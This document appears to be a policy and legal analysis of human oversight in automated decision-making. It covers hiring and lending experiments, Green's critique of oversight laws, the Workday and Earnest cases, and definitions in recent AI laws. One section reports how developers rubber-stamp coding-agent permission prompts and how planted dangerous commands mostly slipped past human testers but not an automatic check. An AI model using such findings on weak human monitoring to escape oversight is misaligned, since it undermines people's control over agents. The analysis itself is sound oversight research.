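Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public did timed sums and played a game in which each received money to invest and chose how much to pay back. The professionals then chose from 12 pairs of these people whom to hire for the sums or lend to in the game. Their pay depended on how well one of their choices had done.

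Some of the professionals decided alone, while others saw grades from one of two programs. The "fair" program ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" one used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which program they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals did not follow either program closely. Even when a program graded one candidate clearly higher, they chose that candidate only about 55 percent of the time, and they followed the fair program no more than the generic one. But the advice did change who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair program, while the generic program led to discrimination against women and Italians.

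These reviewers often overruled the software but still passed on some of its bias. Most would have earned more by following either program's recommendations. Their overrides partly reflected their own preferences. For example, German reviewers tended to favor German applicants.

People followed the advice much more closely in an American experiment that Wilson, Sim and colleagues describe in *No Thoughts Just AI*. The researchers analysed the choices of 528 of the people they recruited online, most of whom had little or no experience of hiring. Each participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and these four had similar qualifications. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the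 other.

The researchers simulated the AI's advice, so they could decide how biased it was. For well-paid jobs, the results were as follows:

| AI advice | How often participants chose more white candidates than others |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% |

When the bias was milder, participants chose candidates at rates close to the AI's. Even participants who rated the AI's advice as poor became much less likely to favour white candidates when the AI recommended only candidates who were not white.

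Review helped slightly in the most extreme cases, where about one choice in ten went against the AI. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations, like those companies use in bias training, chose about 13 percent more candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes. But this result is uncertain, because none of the comparisons between individual groups was statistically significant.

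The experiment is a little unfair to its participants because the four serious candidates were about equally good, so using the AI's advice to break the tie was not an obvious mistake. The bias becomes clear only across many decisions. An employee in arrangement E who sees one loan application at a time has the same difficulty, because each refusal may look reasonable even if the software is refusing too many people of one nationality. Somebody would have to compare hundreds of files to notice the pattern, and an employee who confirms them one by one doesn't make that comparison.

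The European professionals followed the software less closely than the people in the other experiment, perhaps because they were choosing between visibly different candidates and had just written down what they wanted in one. In both experiments, biased advice produced more biased results even though a person made every choice.

### Ben Green's argument against oversight rules

A law that relies on human review may do harm as well as fail to help if reviewers rarely correct the software. Green (2021) made this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* after collecting 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed that officials kept their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

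Green first argues that people cannot do what these policies ask. Some defer to the software, while others overrule it, usually in the wrong cases. For example, judges in several parts of the United States often ignored software's recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score. The usual remedies did not help much. Explaining the software's reasoning sometimes made people trust bad advice more, and training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

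He thinks the task itself is part of the difficulty. Governments buy prediction software because it predicts better than their staff do, then ask the same staff to catch its errors, even though judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

His second claim is about politics, and it goes roughly like this:

1. An agency wants to use software that people suspect of being inaccurate or unfair.
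2. The law allows it on condition that a person has the final say.
3. The person can't correct the faults, for the reasons above.
4. The condition still reassures the public, so the agency keeps the software and has less reason to fix it.
5. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the employee who had the final say.

One of Green's examples is State v. Loomis, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a program's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to show a judge a score that isn't allowed to change any.

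He illustrates the last step with a case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed "sloppy" work by the detectives, who had been careless but had not chosen the software. By the chief's own account, it was wrong 96 percent of the time.

The first claim has more evidence than the second. Green shows that officials cite human review when they defend controversial software, but he doesn't show that they would have given up the software without that defense. Some might have defended its accuracy instead.

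The best reply to Green is that reviewers in most experiments have no information beyond what the software has. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their programs only information that the professionals could also see, so a professional who disagreed with a program was weighing the same facts differently. Outside experiments, reviewers sometimes have more information. A loan officer can call an applicant and learn that last year's missed payments followed a hospital stay. That kind of review may be valuable even if people are worse than software at weighing six facts on a screen.

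Some evidence supports this reply. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare program in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overruled many of its errors. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) aims to assess systematically what influences people's role in consumer credit decisions. HIIG, where several of the researchers work, concludes in its summary of the project's lending case study that human judgement is "indispensable", especially in ambiguous cases. If that is right, a lender would do better to send its employee the fifty unclear applications than to have him confirm all thousand.

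Studies that Green cites found that people make better use of software if they have to reach a provisional decision before they see its advice. The employee in arrangement E sees the word "decline" first, before he can reach a decision of his own.

Green would require an agency to show that its planned review works, and then to get public approval, before it adopts a program. He does not want governments to hand decisions over to software entirely. His critics could accept much of this, but they disagree with him about what should happen when nobody has tested the review, which is usually the case. Article 22 and similar rules generally let a company rely on the reviewer until someone challenges it, while Green would not let an agency start using the program without first testing the review.

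### Developers who approve an agent's actions

Software developers now review machines' work on a much larger scale than any job centre does. Many use AI agents that write and run code, and the companies that sell these agents can count how often users approve, reject or interrupt their actions.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study from February, the company looked at its own coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked for permission before each action unless the user switched to automatic approval. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.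 (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble. This is plausible, and it would mean that a rising approval rate does not show declining oversight, since people can intervene less often and still supervise well.

The figures also fit less favorable explanations. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, and those who distrusted the agent may have left. Experienced users may also give it harder tasks, which need more correction. When Anthropic sorted interruptions by reason, the largest group, at 32 percent, was users supplying missing technical information or corrections. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither number shows whether users noticed the important mistakes.

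*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to following the same people over time. It examined 11,429 reviews of code submitted by AI agents, by 400 repeat reviewers in public software projects. Reviewers approved 28 percent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42 percent in the last tenth. Their comments on particular lines of code fell by 22 percent. Approval of code written by people in those projects did not rise over the same months, so the reviewers had not just become more lenient in general.

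Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because a reviewer whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more code but still inspect it closely. But reviewers also comment less on better code, which weakens that inference. All four of the main agents received updates during the study, and the researchers did not measure the code's quality. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which uses the same collection of reviews, puts the shift at a quarter of a standard deviation, which statisticians usually consider small.

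In August 2026 Anthropic supplied a test with known right answers, which these studies lacked. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users were approving 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic had an outside firm pay 1,053 testers to do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run.

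Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. They refused about 17 percent of the time early on, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught just six of the 116 that the check missed, so adding a person to the check would have raised the total only to 943.

Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. The comparison also leaves out how often the check blocked something harmless. Still, the gap is very wide, and the decline over a session is consistent with people clicking from habit.

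If a law that defines automation by the absence of a person applied to these commands, the arrangement that caught 14 percent of the dangerous ones would count as human-reviewed, and the one that caught 89 percent would count as solely automated. A company that switched from the first to the second would catch more dangerous commands, but it would also take on legal duties.

Anthropic's users were much less likely to approve when the agent showed them a plan for a whole task, and they rejected 39 percent of plans. Some may just have changed their minds about what they wanted, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many errors they caught. But it suggests that people look harder at a few large decisions than at hundreds of small ones, which is what the employee in arrangement E faces.

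### What a low override rate proves

The override rate is often the only number available about a review process. Suppose three banks each use software that refuses 1,000 loan applications, and at each bank employees reverse ten of the refusals, an override rate of 1 percent:

| Bank | Refusals that were wrong | Reversals that were right | Override rate | Wrong refusals left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
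| First | 10 | 10 | 1% | 0 |
| Second | 200 | 10 | 1% | 190 |
| Third | 10 | 0 | 1% | 10 |

The first bank's employees correct all the software's errors and add none, the second's miss nearly all of them, and the third's correct none and lend to ten people who can't repay. An outsider who knows only the override rate can't tell these banks apart. Even a high rate wouldn't prove that employees review decisions well, as the European hiring and lending experiment shows. A law that required a minimum override rate would be a mistake, because the first bank could reach it only by reversing correct refusals.

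The rate at which reviewers change results is much more informative when the software's error rate is also known. Reviewers cannot correct more errors than the results they change. If they change 1 percent of refusals and 20 percent of refusals are wrong, they have corrected at most one error in twenty. A bank could estimate the error rate by having a second team examine a random sample of files from scratch, or test its reviewers directly by including unannounced files with known mistakes.

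Some decisions may have no agreed right answer to compare them with. Two fair-minded recruiters can disagree about who should get an interview, and so can a software company and the employer that uses its product. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) makes this point about the EU's general law on AI, and concludes that for now only expert testimony could prove that automation bias had affected a reviewer. Courts may therefore do better to look at what reviewers did, as the Amsterdam court of appeal did with Uber. An average of 1.2 seconds per claim is stronger evidence of inadequate review than a low override rate, which accurate software could also produce. No one can review a medical claim in that time, however accurate the software is.

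A low override rate alone shows that the review changed few results. If clerks change the software's category in one case out of 100, the other 99 people get the category the software assigned, even where the law treats the decision as made by a person.

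## Laws that apply whether a person or a machine decides, 2022–2026

An American lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant why, whether software or an employee refused it. US laws on job discrimination and do-not-call lists also apply in both cases. These laws regulate what a company does, or the results, so adding a person to the process doesn't exempt the company. The loan applicant in arrangement E can therefore get reasons without anyone first establishing how much the employee's click contributed to the refusal.

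These laws give people few rights specific to automated decisions, and discrimination is hard to prove. Since 2025, the federal government has also been narrowing the kind of discrimination claim best suited to challenging decisions made by software.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender's reasons for denying credit must be specific and include the main ones. The lender must name the factor it actually used, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. Saying that her score was too low or that she failed the lender's internal standards isn't enough.

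A lender using a complex model may know that the software refused someone without knowing why. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB, the consumer finance regulator, said the duty to give accurate reasons for a refusal applies "regardless of the technology used". A lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving those reasons, and not understanding the model is no defence. Some lenders use a second program to estimate afterwards which inputs mattered. The CFPB said they must be able to check those estimates, which may be impossible with some models.

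In September 2023, the CFPB issued another circular about its sample refusal form, which has a checklist of common reasons. A lender does not satisfy the law by ticking the closest reason if it isn't the real one. CFPB (2024), the version in the Federal Register, gives the example of a model that turns down an applicant because of her profession. Telling her that she had "insufficient projected income" would probably break the rule. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague a reason, and the lender may have to name the type of shop.

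The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, but said in its notice that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" (Venable, *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents*, 2025). Lenders must still give reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. The rule against ticking the closest reason also remains, because it is in an appendix to Regulation B that the CFPB did not withdraw. The circulars' worked examples about AI are no longer official policy, and the CFPB may be less interested in enforcing them. A National Consumer Law Center guide (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

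National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the CFPB restated the duty in a "Circular 2026-03" in May 2026. This may be a mistaken reference to Circular 2022-03, which covers the same subject and also dates from May.

### Earnest's model and its underwriters

Massachusetts applied these rules to Earnest Operations, a student loan company whose software and staff both shaped decisions. In July 2025 Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million in a settlement. It denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

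Earnest's software scored each loan applicant and used the score to recommend whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the text of the settlement, the score for refinancing a student loan included the average default rate at the applicant's college until September 2017. The Attorney General alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected anyone without at least a green card, before considering whether they could repay. Earnest had not tested its models for unequal results.

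The allegations about Earnest's staff were just as serious. Until 2018, underwriters could overrule the software on both approval and price, although written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no instructions for weighing them. For example, an underwriter could offer a better rate to someone with a job at a top law firm. Earnest had no practice of recording these exceptions, and some applicants with similar finances got different results. In internal messages, employees discussed individual underwriters' biases.

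It would be hard to say whether a person or a machine made these loan decisions. Employees picked the first model's variables and weights by hand, and the Attorney General alleged that Earnest designed a later model at least partly to replicate the decisions this process had produced. Massachusetts didn't have to settle the question, because it relied on a state law against unfair and deceptive practices as well as the federal credit rules.

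The letters to refused applicants were also faulty. Employees had to choose reasons from a drop-down menu that sometimes left out factors the model scored, such as the rank of the applicant's school. If the true reason was missing, they chose another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes produced none. In those cases, an employee had to work out why the software had refused the loan without being able to see how it reached that result.

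The settlement requires Earnest to test its models and review its underwriters' decisions every year, and to keep records of both for four years. It uses Regulation B's term "judgmental" for decisions in which a person uses discretion, but it sets duties for model-based decisions too. An employee who only confirmed a model's score might not be exercising discretion, but the duties on models would still apply.

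### Workday as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression. He applied for more than 100 jobs through hiring software made by Workday and got none of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability.

Workday had not been deciding whether to employ him itself, but federal discrimination laws also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let his claim go ahead on that basis. Her reasoning went roughly like this:

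1. Screening applications is a traditional part of hiring. Somebody rejects some applicants and sends others on to the next stage.
2. An outside company that does this for an employer can be the employer's agent.
3. Mobley alleged that Workday's software recommended some applicants and rejected others, which would make it a participant in the decision and more than a tool for applying the employer's fixed criteria.
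4. The discrimination laws do not distinguish between handing this work to a person and handing it to software.

The judge also wanted to avoid loopholes in liability, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, had supported Mobley's theory. Without that theory, an applicant might be able to sue only the employer, which may know little about how the software works. People refused loans in Germany had a similar problem when the bank and the credit bureau each referred them to the other.

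Workday says that recruiters decide whom to reject. That argument could not defeat the discrimination claim against it in 2024, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss must assume that the plaintiff's account is true. The discrimination laws also don't contain the word "solely", so it can be enough that the software took part in the decision. If the software screens someone out early, a recruiter's careful review of the remaining applications doesn't help that person. The Supreme Court took a similar view of a written test in Connecticut v. Teal in 1982, holding that an employer could not defend a test that failed too many Black candidates by pointing to the number of Black candidates it eventually promoted.

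In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim against Workday as a group (a "collective"), and more than 15,000 have done so. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the software from California.

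On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age-discrimination collective and to refuse to certify much larger classes, which could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that recruiters at each employer make the decisions, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday was an agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the collective.

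The second point is strong if true, since software can't have harmed people it never assessed. Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker, because most job applications end in rejection or silence. A useful comparison would need the rates for older and younger applicants at both groups of employers.

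In 2024 the argument about recruiters would have kept the software outside the law, and in its new form it could prevent applicants from suing together. If Workday wins, each of the 15,000 would have to sue alone over particular rejections, which few could afford. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

### Eightfold and the law on consumer reports

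In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose customers include Microsoft and Chevron, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and related California laws. Their claims don't require proof of discrimination. They allege that Eightfold collects data about applicants from sources such as social media profiles and sells employers a ranking. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the complaint also alleges that Eightfold labels people "team player" or "introvert" before a person looks at their applications.

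The Fair Credit Reporting Act was written for companies that compile files on people and sell those files to lenders, landlords and employers. If Eightfold is such a company, its score is a "consumer report". An employer would then need an applicant's permission to obtain the score, and the applicant would have the right to be told about it and to dispute mistakes. The employer would also have to notify her if it turned her down "in whole or in part" because of the score. This duty would apply even if a recruiter weighed the score against ten other things, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

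Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April. It argued that it makes software for employers' internal use, and that the Act does not cover software that analyses information applicants provide (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). The ruling may depend largely on where the data came from. A program that only reads the résumé an applicant uploaded looks like an employer's own tool, but it looks more like a reporting agency if it adds material from her social media accounts. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

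The plaintiffs no longer have the regulator's support. The CFPB said in a 2024 circular that the Act can cover algorithmic scores for hiring, but that circular is also listed in the agency's *Withdrawn Guidance*.

If the theory succeeds, companies will argue instead about whether an employer bought a report from someone else. An employer that writes its own scoring software and feeds it only the forms applicants fill in probably isn't buying one. Its applicants would get none of these rights, even if the software worked in exactly the same way.

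### Do-not-call lists

US telephone law has had such a rule since 2003, when the federal government opened a national do-not-call registry. A company may not make sales calls to a home or personal mobile number on the registry unless the person has agreed to them or has a recent business relationship with the company. Someone who gets more than one such call from the same company within twelve months can sue for up to $500 a call, or more if the company broke the rule on purpose.

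Richard Zelma's suit in New Jersey showed that the rule covers live callers. If a homeowner in arrangement A is on the list, the roofing company breaks the rule whether its worker clicks, types all ten digits or leaves the software running unattended. The rule also applies to the recorded clips selling home alarms in arrangement B and the AI voice selling car insurance in arrangement C.

But the registry protects only people who have signed up, whereas the rules on autodialers and artificial voices require consent in advance. It also covers only sales calls, so it would not stop the debt collector in arrangement D or a political campaign. And because it applies however a call is made, a roofer who personally rings ten neighbours must check the list, just like a call centre. This burdens small businesses that cause little of the nuisance, though checking ten numbers is not much work.

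### What the applicant doesn't get

None of these laws gives people a right to have a human reconsider the decision. A refused borrower learns which factors counted against her, but the lender need not explain how or why they did, and generally need not tell her that software was involved. US discrimination law does not require employers to give rejected job applicants any reasons. By contrast, an Austrian energy customer rejected by software could put his case to the company afterwards.

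To win a discrimination case, the applicant has to show more than bad treatment by the software. US law recognises two main kinds of claim. One requires proof that the employer meant to discriminate, and the other, disparate impact, challenges practices that look neutral but produce unequal results. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), for example, the Supreme Court struck down requirements for a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test because they excluded more Black workers and had little to do with doing the job well.

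Under Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, a disparate-impact claim has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes unequal results by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
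3. If it does, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less unequal results.

The first step is difficult when a person and a machine share the work. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a company, and it interviews 30 of the men and 20 of the women. The software may have passed 300 men and 200 women to a recruiter who then interviewed a tenth of each group, in which case the software caused the whole gap. Or it may have passed 300 of each, in which case the recruiter caused it. The interview numbers are the same either way, and only the company knows how many men and women the software passed. Title VII lets a court treat the process as a single practice, but only if the worker also proves that its parts can't be separated.

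Sometimes even the company's data are not enough. In the lawsuit against Workday, 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination claim, but Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to rely on disparate impact as little as possible. The EEOC had published guidance on how the theory applied to hiring software but later deleted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

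The CFPB rewrote Regulation B to say that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, but courts might not accept its reading of the Act. The agency had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded on 9 June 2026 that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. In its view, disparate-impact liability should cover only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. A vendor's evidence that its scores predict performance even slightly might meet that standard.

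The Office mainly argues that the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. It points to New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. An employer that finds its software passing too few Black applicants might be tempted to adjust their scores, which would also be discrimination. This is a serious worry, but an employer can also respond by looking for an equally good test with less unequal results, which the third step already encourages.

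The change matters more for software than for people, because a model has no intentions and its developers may never have thought about race. A lender that considers the default rate at an applicant's college probably does so because it wants to be repaid. If this disadvantages Black applicants more than others, a disparate-impact claim may be the only realistic one. Part of the case against Earnest rested on that theory under the federal credit act, and a state bringing the case today would have to rely more on its own law. The allegation about green cards would also be harder to make, because in January 2026 federal agencies withdrew a warning to lenders about considering immigration status and said that lenders may consider it if they don't use it to discriminate on grounds such as race or national origin (Orrick's *CFPB and DOJ withdraw ECOA guidance on immigration status in credit decisions*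 (2026)).

The Justice Department's opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII. The opinion also doesn't directly affect the age claim against Workday, which falls under a different Act. But two federal appeals courts have held that this Act doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Workday made this argument in January 2026, HR Dive reports, but the age claim was still in the case in November.

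In lending, disparate-impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would continue to treat the theory as valid in employment (Mills, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, 2026). Since 1 October, Connecticut has reportedly barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, though the applicant would still have to prove discrimination.

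## Rewritten definitions: from "solely" to "materially influence", 2019–2026

A law that treats people and machines alike doesn't need to define automation, unless it gives people a right to learn that software was involved, in which case it must define the software in some way. The word "solely" weakens Article 22 of the GDPR because a company can argue that an employee took part. Since 2019, some legislators and regulators have chosen wording that also covers software that only helps a person decide. Others still exempt human decisions but specify what the person must do for the exemption to apply.

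| Law | Operative words | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Technology that "assists or replaces" human judgment | April 2019, with compliance required from April 2020 |
| California's civil rights rules for employers | A process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" | 1 October 2025 |
| California's privacy rules | Technology used to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making | 1 January 2026, with duties on automated decisions from 1 January 2027 |
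| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "No meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision" | 5 February 2026 |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | An assessment that "involves the use of automated processing" | 20 November 2026 |
| Australia's Privacy Act amendments | A program that makes a decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making it | 10 December 2026 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Software used to "materially influence" a decision | 1 January 2027 |
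| California's SB 947 | An employer that relies "primarily" on software to fire or discipline | Signed 30 September 2026 |

The breadth of a definition seems to have depended on its legal consequences. The widest definitions mostly impose light duties or bind only the government. When a definition would have let people refuse the software altogether, businesses opposed it and got a narrower one.

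### Software that assists or facilitates

Canada's directive comes from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets rules for federal departments. It covers software that recommends a decision as well as software that makes one, so a department can't avoid the directive by having an official sign off on the software's recommendation. The department fills in a questionnaire that rates the system's impact at one of four levels. Software may decide alone at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two.

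The directive leaves open how much that person must do, so a department could still satisfy it with an official who confirms everything. But the department would still have its other duties, such as giving notice and explaining the decision. The directive doesn't apply to private companies. A 2022 bill would have extended nearly the same definition to them, but it lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

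California's government uses a similar definition for its own software. The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines an automated decision system as one whose score, classification or recommendation is "used to assist or replace human discretionary decisionmaking" and materially affects people. This is almost the wording of New York City's hiring law, but it omits "substantially", the word that caused most of the trouble there.

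In October 2025 California's Civil Rights Council applied a broad definition to private employers too. Its rules cover any computational process that "facilitates" a human decision about a job or a benefit of employment, so a recruiter who glances at a software-generated score is probably using a covered system. But the rules mainly confirm that California's existing ban on discrimination applies to these systems, and require employers to keep related records for four years. Employers don't have to tell applicants about the software or let them refuse it, so they have little reason to argue that it falls outside the definition.

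From 10 December 2026, an organisation covered by Australia's Privacy Act must update its privacy policy if it feeds personal information into a computer program to make decisions that could significantly affect people, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making them. The policy must separately list the kinds of decisions that programs make alone and the kinds in which a person also takes part.

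This is a sensible way to treat shared decisions, because the organisation has to describe the sharing and gains nothing by denying it. But the duty applies to kinds of decision rather than individual ones. A woman who is refused a loan can learn from the policy that her lender uses software for loans like hers, but not how the software assessed her application.

### Colorado's first act, repealed before it applied

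In 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, a general law on AI in important decisions about people, such as decisions on jobs, loans and housing. It covered AI that made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in making it. A factor was substantial if it was generated by an AI system, assisted in making the decision, and was "capable of altering the outcome", even if the company did not rely on it heavily.

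The act never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to 30 June 2026, and x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in court. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while the case continued (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Senators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May (FastDemocracy, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

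Two weeks is quick for a law of this size, but Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of earlier negotiation between groups that wanted more regulation and others worried about its cost. Many technology companies feared that the 2024 act would drive firms out of the state. A task force convened by the governor had spent six months on a new framework, according to the Colorado House Democrats, and the bill adopted many of its recommendations.

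The sponsors presented the result as a compromise. In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the sponsors argued that people who lose a job or a home because of automated technology deserve to know its criteria and to correct mistakes. Senate President James Coleman called the bill "reasonable for businesses to comply with". Businesses got much of what they wanted. The 2024 act would have required them to take steps to prevent discrimination by their AI systems, but Scace explains that the new one is mainly about notice.

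The new act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that x.AI's lawsuit could delay the act.

### What counts as material influence

The act works in two steps. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* first defines automated decision-making technology (ADMT) very broadly, as technology that processes personal data and generates output "used to make, guide, or assist a decision" about an individual. The output can be a prediction, recommendation, ranking or score, among other things. But the main duties apply only to "covered" ADMT, which means ADMT that someone uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The act counts decisions in seven areas as consequential:

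- education
- employment
- residential property
- financial or lending services
- insurance
- health care
- essential government services and public benefits

Software materially influences a decision if the company uses its output as more than a negligible factor ("a non-de minimis factor") in making the decision and the output affects the outcome. It can affect the outcome by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying", or otherwise "meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made". Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

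The first condition avoids the worst problem with New York City's rules, because nobody has to compare the score's weight with that of every other factor. A score that counts for a tenth of the decision can be covered even if a recruiter's opinion counts for the rest.

The second condition is harder to interpret. Under the 2024 act, a factor had to be capable of altering the outcome, whereas under this condition the output has to affect it. Suppose software recommends refusing a loan to an applicant whom the bank would have refused anyway. The bank could say the recommendation did not affect the outcome. The applicant could point to the rest of the sentence, which treats recommending as one way of affecting an outcome and also covers changes in how the company reaches its decision.

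The applicant's reading fits the act better. A company must give notice before it uses the software to influence a decision, when it can't yet know whether the output will change the result. If the duty depended on the result, the company wouldn't know whether it had to give notice.

Colorado's act lets the attorney general adopt rules on what "materially influence" means, including presumptions, examples and "objective indicators". A presumption that any score shown to the decision-maker has influenced her would make the definition much easier to enforce. A list of safe uses could narrow it, as New York's rules narrowed "substantially".

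### Summaries, chatbots and other exclusions

Many exclusions, such as antivirus programs, calculators and web hosting, are unsurprising. The definition also excludes spreadsheets that a person has to analyse and that don't use machine learning or a language model. Advertising and marketing are not consequential decisions, so the act gives people no new protection against sales calls. It also leaves out fraud prevention, which includes some of the software that locks people out of accounts.

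A general-purpose chatbot is excluded if nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for consequential decisions and it is subject to a policy that prohibits using its output for them. If a manager pastes five résumés into such a chatbot and asks which applicant to interview, the company would find it hard to argue that nobody intended the chatbot for such a decision. The chatbot's developer did not intend that use, so it has a much stronger claim to the exclusion.

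The exclusions for summaries may matter more as AI agents prepare more of the files people use to make decisions. One clause excludes a tool used only to condense, sort, translate, draft or pass on material that a person will check in administrative work. Another excludes using ADMT to summarise information for human review, but only if the system doesn't produce a score, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the decision.

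The second clause is drafted more carefully than the first. If a program reduces a twelve-page application to one paragraph and leaves out the applicant's best reference, it can decide the case without scoring anyone. The applicant could argue that choosing which facts matter is an inference. The company would answer that the legislature meant to exempt summarising. The act doesn't resolve this, but the attorney general could by issuing a rule.

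Certain sectors also have their own provisions, some of which Holland & Knight (2026) describe as absent or underdeveloped in the 2024 act. Insurers already subject to Colorado's rules on algorithms count as complying when they sell insurance. Health providers and insurers covered by federal privacy law are mostly exempt, except in hiring. A lender can use the refusal notice that federal credit law requires if it also contains what Colorado requires.

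### Human review after a refusal

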